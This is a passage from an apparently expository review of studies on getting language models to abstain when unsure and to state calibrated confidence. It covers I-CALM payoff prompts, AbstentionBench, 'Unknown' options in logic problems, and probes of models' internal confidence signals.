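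The norms gave a smaller but repeatable gain. Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini under eight payoff settings each, and adding the norms raised J in all sixteen comparisons. They also tested each norm individually on GPT-5 mini. Without norms, 42% of its answers were wrong. The norm against making assumptions without evidence lowered this to 37%, and the full list lowered it to 36%. The norm about honoring reason, clarity and understanding lowered it to 38%, even though it doesn't mention uncertainty.

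Zong and colleagues take the differences between norms as evidence that the effect depends on the norms' content, not just on adding instructions. This evidence is weak because the comparison included no norms unrelated to truth or care, such as rules about politeness, and nearly any one of the five achieved most of the improvement. The norms' wording may make the whole context more serious, and so make cautious replies more likely.

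Mentioning abstention in the prompt made the models answer fewer questions, even without a reward for abstaining. When Zong and colleagues included the penalty and the confidence request but did not mention abstaining, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions. Permission to say "I don't know" reduced this to 84%. Stating that abstaining would earn 0 points reduced it to 75%, although abstaining had already earned nothing. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.4 reduced it to 68%. More than half of the total drop therefore came from mentioning abstention, before the prompt offered any reward for it. For GPT-4o mini, permission alone lowered coverage from 98% to 68%, and stating the zero reward did not lower it further.

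### Other questions and models

Zong and colleagues tested the five models on PopQA, SimpleQA-Verified and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. I-CALM had a higher J than the versions without norms in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA-Verified, where the norms raised error capture from 35% to 45% but lowered retention from 83% to 67%, so J fell from 0.18 to 0.12.

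This count compares I-CALM only with reduced versions of itself. Confidence ranking beat I-CALM for GPT-5 mini, and the plain instruction had a higher J for Gemini on SimpleQA-Verified (0.18 versus 0.09), though at lower coverage.

The benefit also varied widely. On TriviaQA, GPT-5 mini already made few errors, and the error rate among its answers fell only from 14.5% to 13.6%. On SimpleQA-Verified the rate hardly changed, from 87.3% to 87.1%. I-CALM helped most on PopQA, where the models had many errors to catch and also many right answers to keep.

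All three sets contain short factual questions whose answers a grader can check. Zong and colleagues did not test questions that have no answer or leave out necessary information, and they caution that the behavior may change in longer conversations. A best guess would also be hard to grade in an essay or advice, where a reply can be partly right.

### Sorting answers without adding knowledge

I-CALM improved GPT-5 mini's visible answers by getting it to withhold the ones that were more likely to be wrong. If it had helped the model remember more facts, the model would have got more questions right when its best guesses counted as answers. Counting those guesses, GPT-5 mini got 55.0% of the PopQA questions wrong with I-CALM, compared with at most 53.6% with the bare prompt, counting every missing answer as an error.

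GPT-4o mini lost slightly more accuracy, with errors rising from about 59% to 63%. Careless guessing after abstentions explains little of this, because errors were already 62% with the prompt that asked for a confidence and announced payoffs but never mentioned "I don't know". Something about the longer prompt or its format made the answers a little worse. A developer who switched from the bare prompt to I-CALM would therefore lose more right answers than the retention figure implies. Measured against the bare prompt's totals, GPT-4o mini's J would be about 0.39 instead of 0.48.

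When GPT-5 mini received only the norm against assumptions without evidence, its errors over all questions rose to 61%, from 56% without norms. Careless or unwilling guessing may have played a larger part here, because a model told to assume nothing without evidence may not give its best guess.

A prompt can occasionally improve forced accuracy too. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B's error rate fell from 43% with the bare prompt to 29% with a prompt that included a penalty and a confidence request but no abstention reward or norms. The model still answered 99.5% of the questions, so abstention cannot explain the drop. The new prompt supplied no facts, so most likely the bare prompt had led Llama to give badly formed answers to questions it could answer.

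### Does the model follow the payoffs?

The previous section derived a confidence threshold from the penalty alone. A reward for abstaining raises it. Suppose a right answer earns R, a wrong one costs β, abstaining earns γ, and the model's answer is right with probability p. Answering is better when

pR − (1 − p)β > γ

which rearranges to

p > (γ + β) / (R + β)

For I-CALM, this gives (0.4 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 70%. To test whether GPT-5 mini followed such a rule, Zong and colleagues changed one payoff at a time to an extreme value, using the version without norms:

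| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer only above | Coverage | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 68% | 41% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 74% | 44% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 68% | 42% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | 43% | 28% |

The model answered as many questions with a penalty of 100 as with a penalty of 1, although at 100 it should have answered almost none. It would have lost about 28 points per question on average, whereas always abstaining would have earned 0.4. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when they raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100.

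GPT-5 mini's stated confidences were spread over much of the range, and it gave many answers with a confidence below the 99.4% threshold. This suggests that it was not following the rule, rather than following it while being very overconfident. Wang and colleagues point out that a model's decisions might follow an internal probability that differs from the one it writes. That possibility would be harder to rule out if the penalty were the only test.

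The abstention reward of 40 avoids this problem because even a right answer earns 39 points less than "I don't know". A model that maximized its points would therefore never answer, whatever its chance of being right. GPT-5 mini still answered 43% of the questions, although the larger reward lowered its coverage by 25 percentage points.

A more charitable explanation is that the model may have put the prompt's literal instruction, or a trained habit of honesty, ahead of the score. The prompt tells the model to say "I don't know" if it truly doesn't know, so a model that knows the answer would have to claim falsely that it doesn't to collect the 40 points. The result therefore shows that the payoffs did not control the decision, but not that the model was unable to work out which reply would earn the most points.

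Less extreme payoffs create no such conflict, and the model did not follow those closely either. The next table gives GPT-5 mini's coverage for eight settings, all with +1 for a right answer. (The setting with a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4 has a coverage of 69% here and 68% above because the figures come from different runs.)

| Penalty | Abstention reward | Answer only above | Coverage without norms | Coverage with norms |
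|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 77% | 66% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 76% | 68% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 74% | 63% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 74% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 69% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 65% | 61% |

With no norms and no penalty, raising the threshold from 20% to 80% reduced coverage by only three percentage points. With norms and a penalty of 1, coverage was highest at the highest threshold. Settings with the same threshold also gave different results. At 80%, for example, the model answered 74% of the questions without a penalty and 68% with one. Whether there is a penalty seems to matter more than how large it is relative to the other payoffs.

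Some of these small differences are probably noise. When Zong and colleagues multiplied all three payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000, the threshold stayed at 70%, so coverage should not have changed. With norms, coverage ranged from 51% to 58%, a larger difference than raising the abstention reward from 0.2 to 0.8 made in either half of the table. A developer therefore cannot set GPT-5 mini's caution precisely by adjusting the payoffs.

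The results fit a general shift toward abstaining better than a calculation based on the payoffs. Words about penalties, rewards, humility and not knowing make the model more likely to abstain, and its own uncertainty influences which questions it skips. Zong and colleagues likewise describe the payoffs as moving the model along a fixed trade-off between coverage and errors. This also explains how J can be well above zero when the model ignores the threshold, because the model can choose the right questions to skip without skipping the right number of them.

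Experiments with other models support this interpretation. Kumaran and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 27B the threshold instruction they had used for GPT-4o, and it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The wording of the instruction affected how often Gemma abstained. When they had another model write 20 paraphrases that kept the same rule, 13 of them led Gemma to abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

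GPT-5 mini had little room to work out a threshold, so with more reasoning it might still calculate one instead of just following the tendency. But reasoning alone does not seem to be enough. When Wang and colleagues tested the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 on very hard questions with penalties of 10 and above, it made the choice implied by its stated confidence only 12% of the time. Telling the model which steps to take may help more. Moon describes an earlier experiment with multiple-choice questions in which leading models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. I-CALM asks for everything in one reply, with the decision first.

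## Offering the model a way to abstain

The questions in the I-CALM experiments all had answers, but real users also ask questions that have no answer or leave out essential information. Kirichenko and colleagues, who built AbstentionBench, found that models abstained too rarely on unanswerable questions and that a system prompt helped. Ling and colleagues, however, found that an "Unknown" option made models abstain on logic problems they could often solve.

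### How AbstentionBench counts abstention

AbstentionBench mixes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions with answerable ones. To build it, Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They made three more by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, so one problem became just "How many bolts in total does it take?"

A model gets credit for abstaining if it writes "I don't know", asks for the missing detail, corrects a false premise or adds a clear caveat. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample. Its instructions included a label for whether the question called for abstention, which may have biased its verdicts towards that label.

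The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Most models had a precision close to 100% on most datasets, so they rarely abstained on answerable questions.

Recall was much lower. The best of the 20 models, Qwen2.5 32B, averaged 71%, and GPT-4o averaged 69%. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 reached 66% with 8 billion weights and 68% with 405 billion. The type of question mattered far more. Recall was almost perfect on a set of questions about unknowable things, but close to zero on multiple-choice medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

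### Reasoning training and abstention

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers train it mainly on problems with checkable answers. One might expect such a model to notice missing information more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues found the opposite when they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them:

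| Ordinary model → reasoning version | Recall on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

The reported average drop of 24% is in percentage points, as the table shows, so the reasoning versions lost about a third of their correct abstentions. The drop also occurred in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train these models most heavily.

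The traces often contained doubt that was missing from the answers. One shortened problem asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, without giving the ladder's length or any other speed. The trace from s1.1 included several remarks that the length was missing. The model then tried lengths that might fit one of the four options and chose 6√2 meters per second. It interpreted the problem about bolts as a question about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. When the judge read the traces along with the answers, recall rose but precision fell, because the traces also contained doubt about questions the models could answer.

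Part of the drop may come from the test procedure. The researchers stopped each trace after about 4,000 tokens, and the trace about the bolts breaks off mid-sentence. For s1.1, they also inserted the words "Final Answer:", which invite a definite reply. However, too little time to reason doesn't seem to be the cause. When they raised the limit for s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy improved, but recall stayed the same or fell.

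Not all reasoning models fit this pattern. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 66%, about the same as most ordinary models, and raising its reasoning effort had no consistent effect. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer results are similar. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models did worse at abstaining relative to answering, and wrote long traces for questions on which they should have abstained, even though they identified the missing information early.

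The size of the effect varies by model. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on AbstentionBench before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards correct final answers. Recall fell by only 2 to 4 points in three Qwen3 models but by 17 points in the small Llama 3.2 3B.

### A system prompt that lists the reasons to abstain

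Kirichenko and colleagues then tried to raise recall with a system prompt. It instructs the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient, gives December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, and rules out personal opinions. For questions that are nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption, the instruction is "you question the user and ask for clarification instead of providing an answer".

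The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. The researchers plot these gains but don't give the numbers. The prompt covers nearly every kind of unanswerable question in the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would also notice problems the prompt doesn't cover.

Li and colleagues do give numbers for newer open models, which they tested with and without an explicit instruction to abstain. Their main subject is a training method, but the weights stay fixed within each row of this table, so each row compares two prompts on a frozen model:

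| Model | Recall | Precision | Needless abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36.9% → 60.3% | 88.4% → 79.6% | 4% → 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 54.5% | 87.6% → 82.0% | 4% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.7% → 59.5% | 90.6% → 85.6% | 4% → 9% |
| Qwen3-14B after mathematics training | 45.2% → 49.9% | 92.8% → 92.3% | 3% → 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% → 54.2% | 84.5% → 78.1% | 6% → 13% |

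The last column can be calculated from recall, precision and the overall abstention rate, which together imply that about 47% of the test questions were unanswerable. In most rows, the instruction raised recall by 14 to 23 points and needless abstention by only 5 to 9 points, so it did not make the models abstain at random. The instruction had much less effect on the mathematics-trained Qwen3-14B, although 4B and 8B models with the same kind of training gained 20 and 14 points of recall.

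Precision looks high partly because nearly half of the questions are unanswerable. If only 50 of 1,000 questions from real users were unanswerable and Qwen3-14B abstained at the rates in the third row, the instruction would raise correct abstentions from about 19 to 30 and needless ones from about 33 to 83. Only about a quarter of all abstentions would then be correct. Whether the instruction is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions and how much harm a made-up answer does compared with an unnecessary refusal.

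Training a model to abstain does not remove this dependence on the prompt. Li and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B trained with rewards for abstaining correctly. Its recall was 72.0% with the instruction and 48.2% without it.

### Adding "Unknown" to logic problems

In each problem, Ling and colleagues gave the model some facts and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. They took 500 problems from FLD, a computer-generated set whose problems require up to 20 steps of deduction, and 500 from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary English. Half of the conclusions were true and half were false, so the answer "Unknown" was never correct in the main test.

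In a version revised in 2026, they tested three commercial models with and without "Unknown" as an additional option. On average, the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems. The largest drop was for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, from 61.9% to 23.2%. The table also shows what happened to wrong answers, which can be calculated from the accuracy and abstention rates:

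| Model and problem set | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstained | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% → 53.0% | 21.6% → 4.6% | 42.4% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% → 23.2% | 38.1% → 7.4% | 69.4% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% → 54.1% | 23.5% → 7.3% | 38.6% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% → 75.4% | 13.0% → 5.2% | 19.4% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% → 72.0% | 15.8% → 5.8% | 22.2% | 0.49 |
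| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% → 79.2% | 12.0% → 5.4% | 15.4% | 0.45 |

The targeting score J assumes that the models gave the same answers as before whenever they did not abstain. (A partner company hosted the models on its own machines, and Ling and colleagues warn that they performed very differently from the public versions, so the exact figures may not apply to the models that customers use.)

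The researchers call the effect "abstention inflation" and attribute it to the extra option rather than to genuine uncertainty. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference, and moving the option to another position changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the rate by at most 6.2 points.

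By contrast, adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Difficulty alone does not explain this small drop. GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% of LogiQA's four-option logic questions right, but when it could choose "Unknown", it did so for just 5.6% of them, which was too few given how often it was wrong.

### What "Unknown" meant in the prompt

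The wording of the prompts suggests another explanation. Without the extra option, the model had to judge whether an FLD conclusion was logically true or false. With it, the model had to judge whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined given the facts", so "unknown" could also mean that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that fails to find a 15-step proof may therefore answer "unknown" because it wrongly concludes that no proof exists, rather than because it is unsure.

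This also weakens the test with random words, which is a useful control only if nothing else in the prompt gives the random word a meaning. The prompt still mentioned "undetermined" when it listed the options as True, False and Cerulean, so a model could easily infer what "Cerulean" stood for. One model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The prompt for four-option questions never mentioned undetermined answers, which may be one reason the models rarely chose "Unknown" there. No experiment has added the option to the logic problems without also changing the question.

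Ling and colleagues also asked the models whether they had abstained because the problem was too difficult or because the information given was insufficient to determine an answer. In each combination of model and problem set, the models chose insufficient information for at least 94.6% of the abstentions. The researchers conclude that the models could not recognise their own ability. But if "Unknown" meant "undetermined given the facts", choosing insufficient information restates the model's answer. That explanation is false, but it is consistent with the model having misjudged the problem.

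As in the AbstentionBench experiments, the models abstained far more often when they should. They chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of 600 other problems where it was the correct label, compared with 34.5% of problems with a definite answer. The two studies seem to conflict mainly because one focuses on missed abstentions and the other on needless ones.

### Whether the abstentions were mistakes

Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and asked the skipped problems again to see whether the models could have solved them. The models got about 66% right, which is above the 50% expected from guessing but well below the 79% they had scored on all problems without the option. The models were therefore somewhat more likely to abstain on problems they found harder. Abstention also became more common as proofs required more steps, although it could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps.

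The researchers estimate how many solutions the models knew by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses. If it knows a share α of the skipped problems, its accuracy on them is

α + (1 − α) / 2 = 0.66

which gives α = 0.32. By this estimate, the models knew the answer to about a third of the problems they skipped.

However, the repeated question was not neutral. It included an instruction to pay more attention and a statement that the problem could be solved, and it gave the model a second attempt. The original test without "Unknown" gives a lower figure. With the option added, the models gave 19.8 fewer right answers per 100 problems and abstained on 34.5. If their other answers stayed the same, they had originally solved only about 57.4% of the problems they later abstained on. Putting 0.574 into the formula gives α ≈ 0.15.

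GPT-5.4-nano's results on FLD show the largest fall in accuracy but the weakest evidence that it knew the answers. It got about 62% right without "Unknown" and 23% with it. A model that solved 24% of true-or-false problems and guessed the rest would also get about 62% right. When the researchers made GPT-5.4-nano answer the problems it had skipped, it got 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Much of the accuracy it lost had probably come from lucky guesses. This partly explains its low J of 0.18, since J counts a withheld lucky guess as the loss of a right answer.

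Over all six combinations, offering "Unknown" removed about 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones per 100 problems. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, the option raises the score when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.35 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold above about 57%, as derived earlier. The option might therefore help in a program that checks legal conditions but not in a homework helper. With all the problems pooled, the average J was about 0.46, similar to what I-CALM achieved on PopQA, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

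The models also tended to abstain repeatedly on the same problems. In three further runs, they chose "Unknown" every time on 66.1% of the problems they had skipped. Ling and colleagues calculate that the figure would be only 8.2% if abstentions were random and independent, with the same probability for every problem. This rules out chance alone, but abstentions due to difficulty would also repeat, because a hard problem stays hard in every run.

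### Reasoning traces and internal layers

Ling and colleagues argue that the models often worked out the right answer and then replaced it with "Unknown". To test this, they used a separate language model to judge whether each reasoning trace supported "true", "false" or neither. Its verdict disagreed with the correct label for 34.4% of traces when "Unknown" was not an option and 37.0% when it was. Accuracy fell much more, which suggests that the option changed the final answers more than the reasoning.

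The evidence is weaker for the problems on which the models abstained. On these, 40.6% of the traces supported the right answer and 37.4% supported the wrong one, a difference the researchers acknowledge in their appendix could be due to chance. Adding the option to abstain also increased the share of mismatched traces on these problems from 49.7% to 59.4%, so the reasoning did change.

Two of their examples show the problem. In one, GPT-5.4-nano found a complete five-step proof when its only options were true and false. When it could also answer "Unknown", it looked for a direct statement of one intermediate step, didn't find it, and stopped. The extra option seems to have cut the search short rather than hidden an answer the model had already found.

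In the other example, the premises imply that Jack is human and therefore not a phone. The model's trace reached only the conclusion that Jack need not be an iPhone, and the model answered "Uncertain". The researchers count this trace as support for the correct label, "false". But showing that a statement need not be true does not prove it false, so the trace was consistent with the model's answer.

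They also examined the layers, or successive stages of computation, in Olmo 3 7B, an open model. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the activity at each layer, which roughly indicates the most likely token at that point. Adding "Unknown" to the prompt made that token more likely, mostly in the last eight of the 33 layers. The effect was largest in the version trained on example instructions and replies, and almost absent in a version that had received reinforcement learning without that training.

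This supports the idea that instruction training makes models more responsive to the option to abstain. It doesn't show that the earlier layers contained the right answer, because the researchers did not look for "true" or "false" there. A rise in the probability of "Unknown" is also unsurprising, since only one of the two prompts lists it as an answer. In Google's Gemma 4 family, instruction training raised abstention in the two smaller models but hardly changed it in the two larger ones, so the effect may be weaker in more capable models.

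### The same instruction on different models

If permission to abstain mostly makes a model more cautious in general, the number of needless abstentions it causes should depend on the model and the questions. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of activation steering and compares it with a plain instruction to reply "unanswerable" when the model cannot answer from the image or text, and not to guess. The paper describes prompting as "a coarse global control" that increases needless abstentions along with correct ones.

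They tested two small open models that accept images, LLaVA 1.6 7B and Qwen3.5-2B. UNK-VQA and MM-UPD are sets of questions about images. The MM-UPD row below uses the part in which some questions don't match their images. The last two rows use text questions from AbstentionBench.

| Model and questions | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, UNK-VQA | 37.5% → 6.1% | 33.2% → 93.8% |
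| LLaVA, MM-UPD | 76.3% → 63.0% | 78.1% → 97.1% |
| Qwen, UNK-VQA | 43.4% → 43.0% | 12.6% → 16.4% |
| Qwen, MM-UPD | 86.8% → 86.0% | 44.2% → 63.0% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 71.3% → 67.5% | 71.0% → 82.4% |
| Qwen, questions needing several facts | 48.3% → 36.0% | 83.3% → 90.9% |

On UNK-VQA, the abstention instruction made LLaVA abstain on nearly every question but hardly affected Qwen. On mismatched images, the instruction improved Qwen's abstention selectively: it abstained correctly 19 points more often and lost less than one point of accuracy on answerable questions. The effect also varied by model on PopQA, where the plain "I don't know" instruction affected Llama-3-8B far more than GPT-5 mini.

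In the image tests, the models already had an abstention option before they received the instruction, so the first four rows show the effect of encouraging them to use it. LLaVA also had few correct answers to lose on UNK-VQA, because it got only 37.5% of the answerable questions right before the instruction. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, it would have scored higher by never answering.

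Hasanov and colleagues judge the methods on UNK-VQA by the harmonic mean of the two columns, which is low if either figure is low. The instruction lowered LLaVA's score from 35.2 to 11.5. It raised Qwen's score from 19.5 to 23.7 on UNK-VQA and from 71.1 to 74.2 on mathematics, but lowered it from 61.1 to 51.6 on questions needing several facts. The harmonic mean treats the two kinds of question as equally important, but a real application may receive far more of one kind.

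A prompt can also give the model a procedure for deciding whether to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer: Evaluating Abstention in Multimodal Reasoning Systems* (2026) tests a prompt that instructs models to first work out which evidence is present and which is missing. On one set of image questions, this gave 64.3% accuracy on answerable questions and 62.8% on unanswerable ones, the best result on that set for any method using a single model. On questions about documents, the same prompt gave 46.4% on answerable questions and 82.8% on unanswerable ones, so the balance between answering and abstaining still shifted with the type of question.

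## Asking the model how confident it is

A prompt that allows the model to abstain lets it decide when to do so. A developer can instead have the model answer every question and state how confident it is, then reject answers below a confidence cut-off. In the I-CALM experiments, this worked well for GPT-5 mini and badly for Llama-3-8B, because the method depends on how well the stated confidence predicts errors.

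### Ways of asking

Prompts usually ask for a percentage. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) used the sentence "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." A prompt can also list phrases to choose from. Kumaran and colleagues showed models their own earlier answers and offered ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Other prompts ask for several guesses with a probability for each, so that the model has to produce alternatives to its first answer.

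Tian, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the several-guesses prompt in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They found that models trained on human feedback could state confidence levels better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues soon compared many such prompts in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* and found that the models remained miscalibrated.

A model's stated confidence can differ from the token probability of its answer. Token probability measures how likely the model is to produce that exact wording. A model that would write "Mozart" 45% of the time and "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart" another 45% names the same composer 90% of the time, but each wording has a probability of only 45%. Stated confidence is itself generated text, and training may have made "95" likely after almost any answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points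 out that either measure can be well calibrated while the other is not.

### Near-maximum confidence on almost every answer

Cacioli tested seven instruction-tuned open models with 3 to 9 billion weights on 524 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Most models got only 59–76% of the questions right. Two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never stated a confidence below 50%.

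The few lower numbers did carry some information. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. But neither a cut-off nor rescaling can separate answers that all have the same stated confidence.

Replacing the percentage with the ten phrases made the results worse, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. This is probably because the prompt asked the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above", without reasoning or explanation, when the model had not yet given an answer. The same list works when the prompt already contains an answer, as in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

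Larger models do better, though not all of them. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished four-option questions, a quarter of which only someone who had been at a particular place and time could answer. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and stated confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers.

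Newer models can still be very overconfident. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated unless the relevant evidence was buried. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's average confidence was 16 percentage points above its accuracy.

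The gap was much larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It estimated an average chance of 61.7% and settled 10.3% of them. This selection exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the problems that the model rates as promising will include many that it has overrated.

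Training models to reason has not removed the problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and stated confidence clustered at high values for both wrong and right answers.

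### How much the wording and the scale matter

A model's stated confidence depends partly on which numbers it tends to use. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right on 85% of those questions. When the researchers changed the range to 60–100, the models still chose numbers near the top.

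A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better. Dai and Wang measured how much of the available information about right and wrong answers the confidence captured, with 1 meaning all of it. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 0 to 5 was worse than the other two scales for every model.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the confidence question in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. For example, they asked for the probability that the answer was wrong instead of right, which should give an equivalent result. But rewording the question moved the model's confidence across a cut-off of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers, depending on the wording and the model.

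In the same experiment, however, the confidence that the models stated along with their answers was very informative. On 99 TriviaQA questions, its AUROC was 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash, against 0.53 to 0.68 for Cacioli's small models on the same kind of question. (The two larger models made only eight and nine errors, so these figures are imprecise.)

Meyer and colleagues also checked every apparent error by hand. Of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors, four were correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected and one was disputed. A model that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident if the grader marks it wrong, so careless grading can make a model seem worse calibrated than it is. Grading mistakes cannot explain the results for the small models, which got far more questions wrong.

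### What happens inside the model

A model might state high confidence because its internal activity contains no sign of an error, or because such a sign has too little effect on the number it writes. Researchers have to look at the internal activity to tell these two causes apart.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contains a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The model's activity at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so its activity at the line break cannot depend on the request.

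Yet changing the activity at that line break changed the stated confidence. In one experiment, the researchers copied the activity there from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions had no such effect. The researchers concluded that the network automatically assesses an answer as it produces it, then retrieves this assessment when prompted for a rating.

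With a shorter prompt, preventing the model from using the activity at the line break when it writes the rating changed the rating's first token in about 21% of cases, compared with 10% when an irrelevant position was blocked. The line break is therefore only one of several routes by which the assessment reaches the output.

The assessment reflected more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. However, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

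Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of error in the internal activity of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They collected 50 answers to each question and recorded the share that were correct. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts this share from the model's internal activity before it starts to answer. In Qwen, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

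Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The activity that predicts whether the model will be right is therefore almost unrelated to the activity that predicts how confident it will say it is.

That result depends partly on the method. Two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and many different probes can fit the same data about equally well. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions and again found about as much overlap as between random sets. But when they defined each direction as the average activity for high confidence (or accuracy) minus the average for low, the similarity reached 0.26. The confidence and accuracy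 signals are probably weakly related, at least when the prompt asks only for confidence.

When Miao and Ungar asked the model in one prompt to rate its confidence and solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". The name is questionable, because they asked for the rating first and recorded the activity before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem must have caused the change.

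*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. This stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the spread of the model's token probabilities and 0.84 for the best probe of its internal activity.

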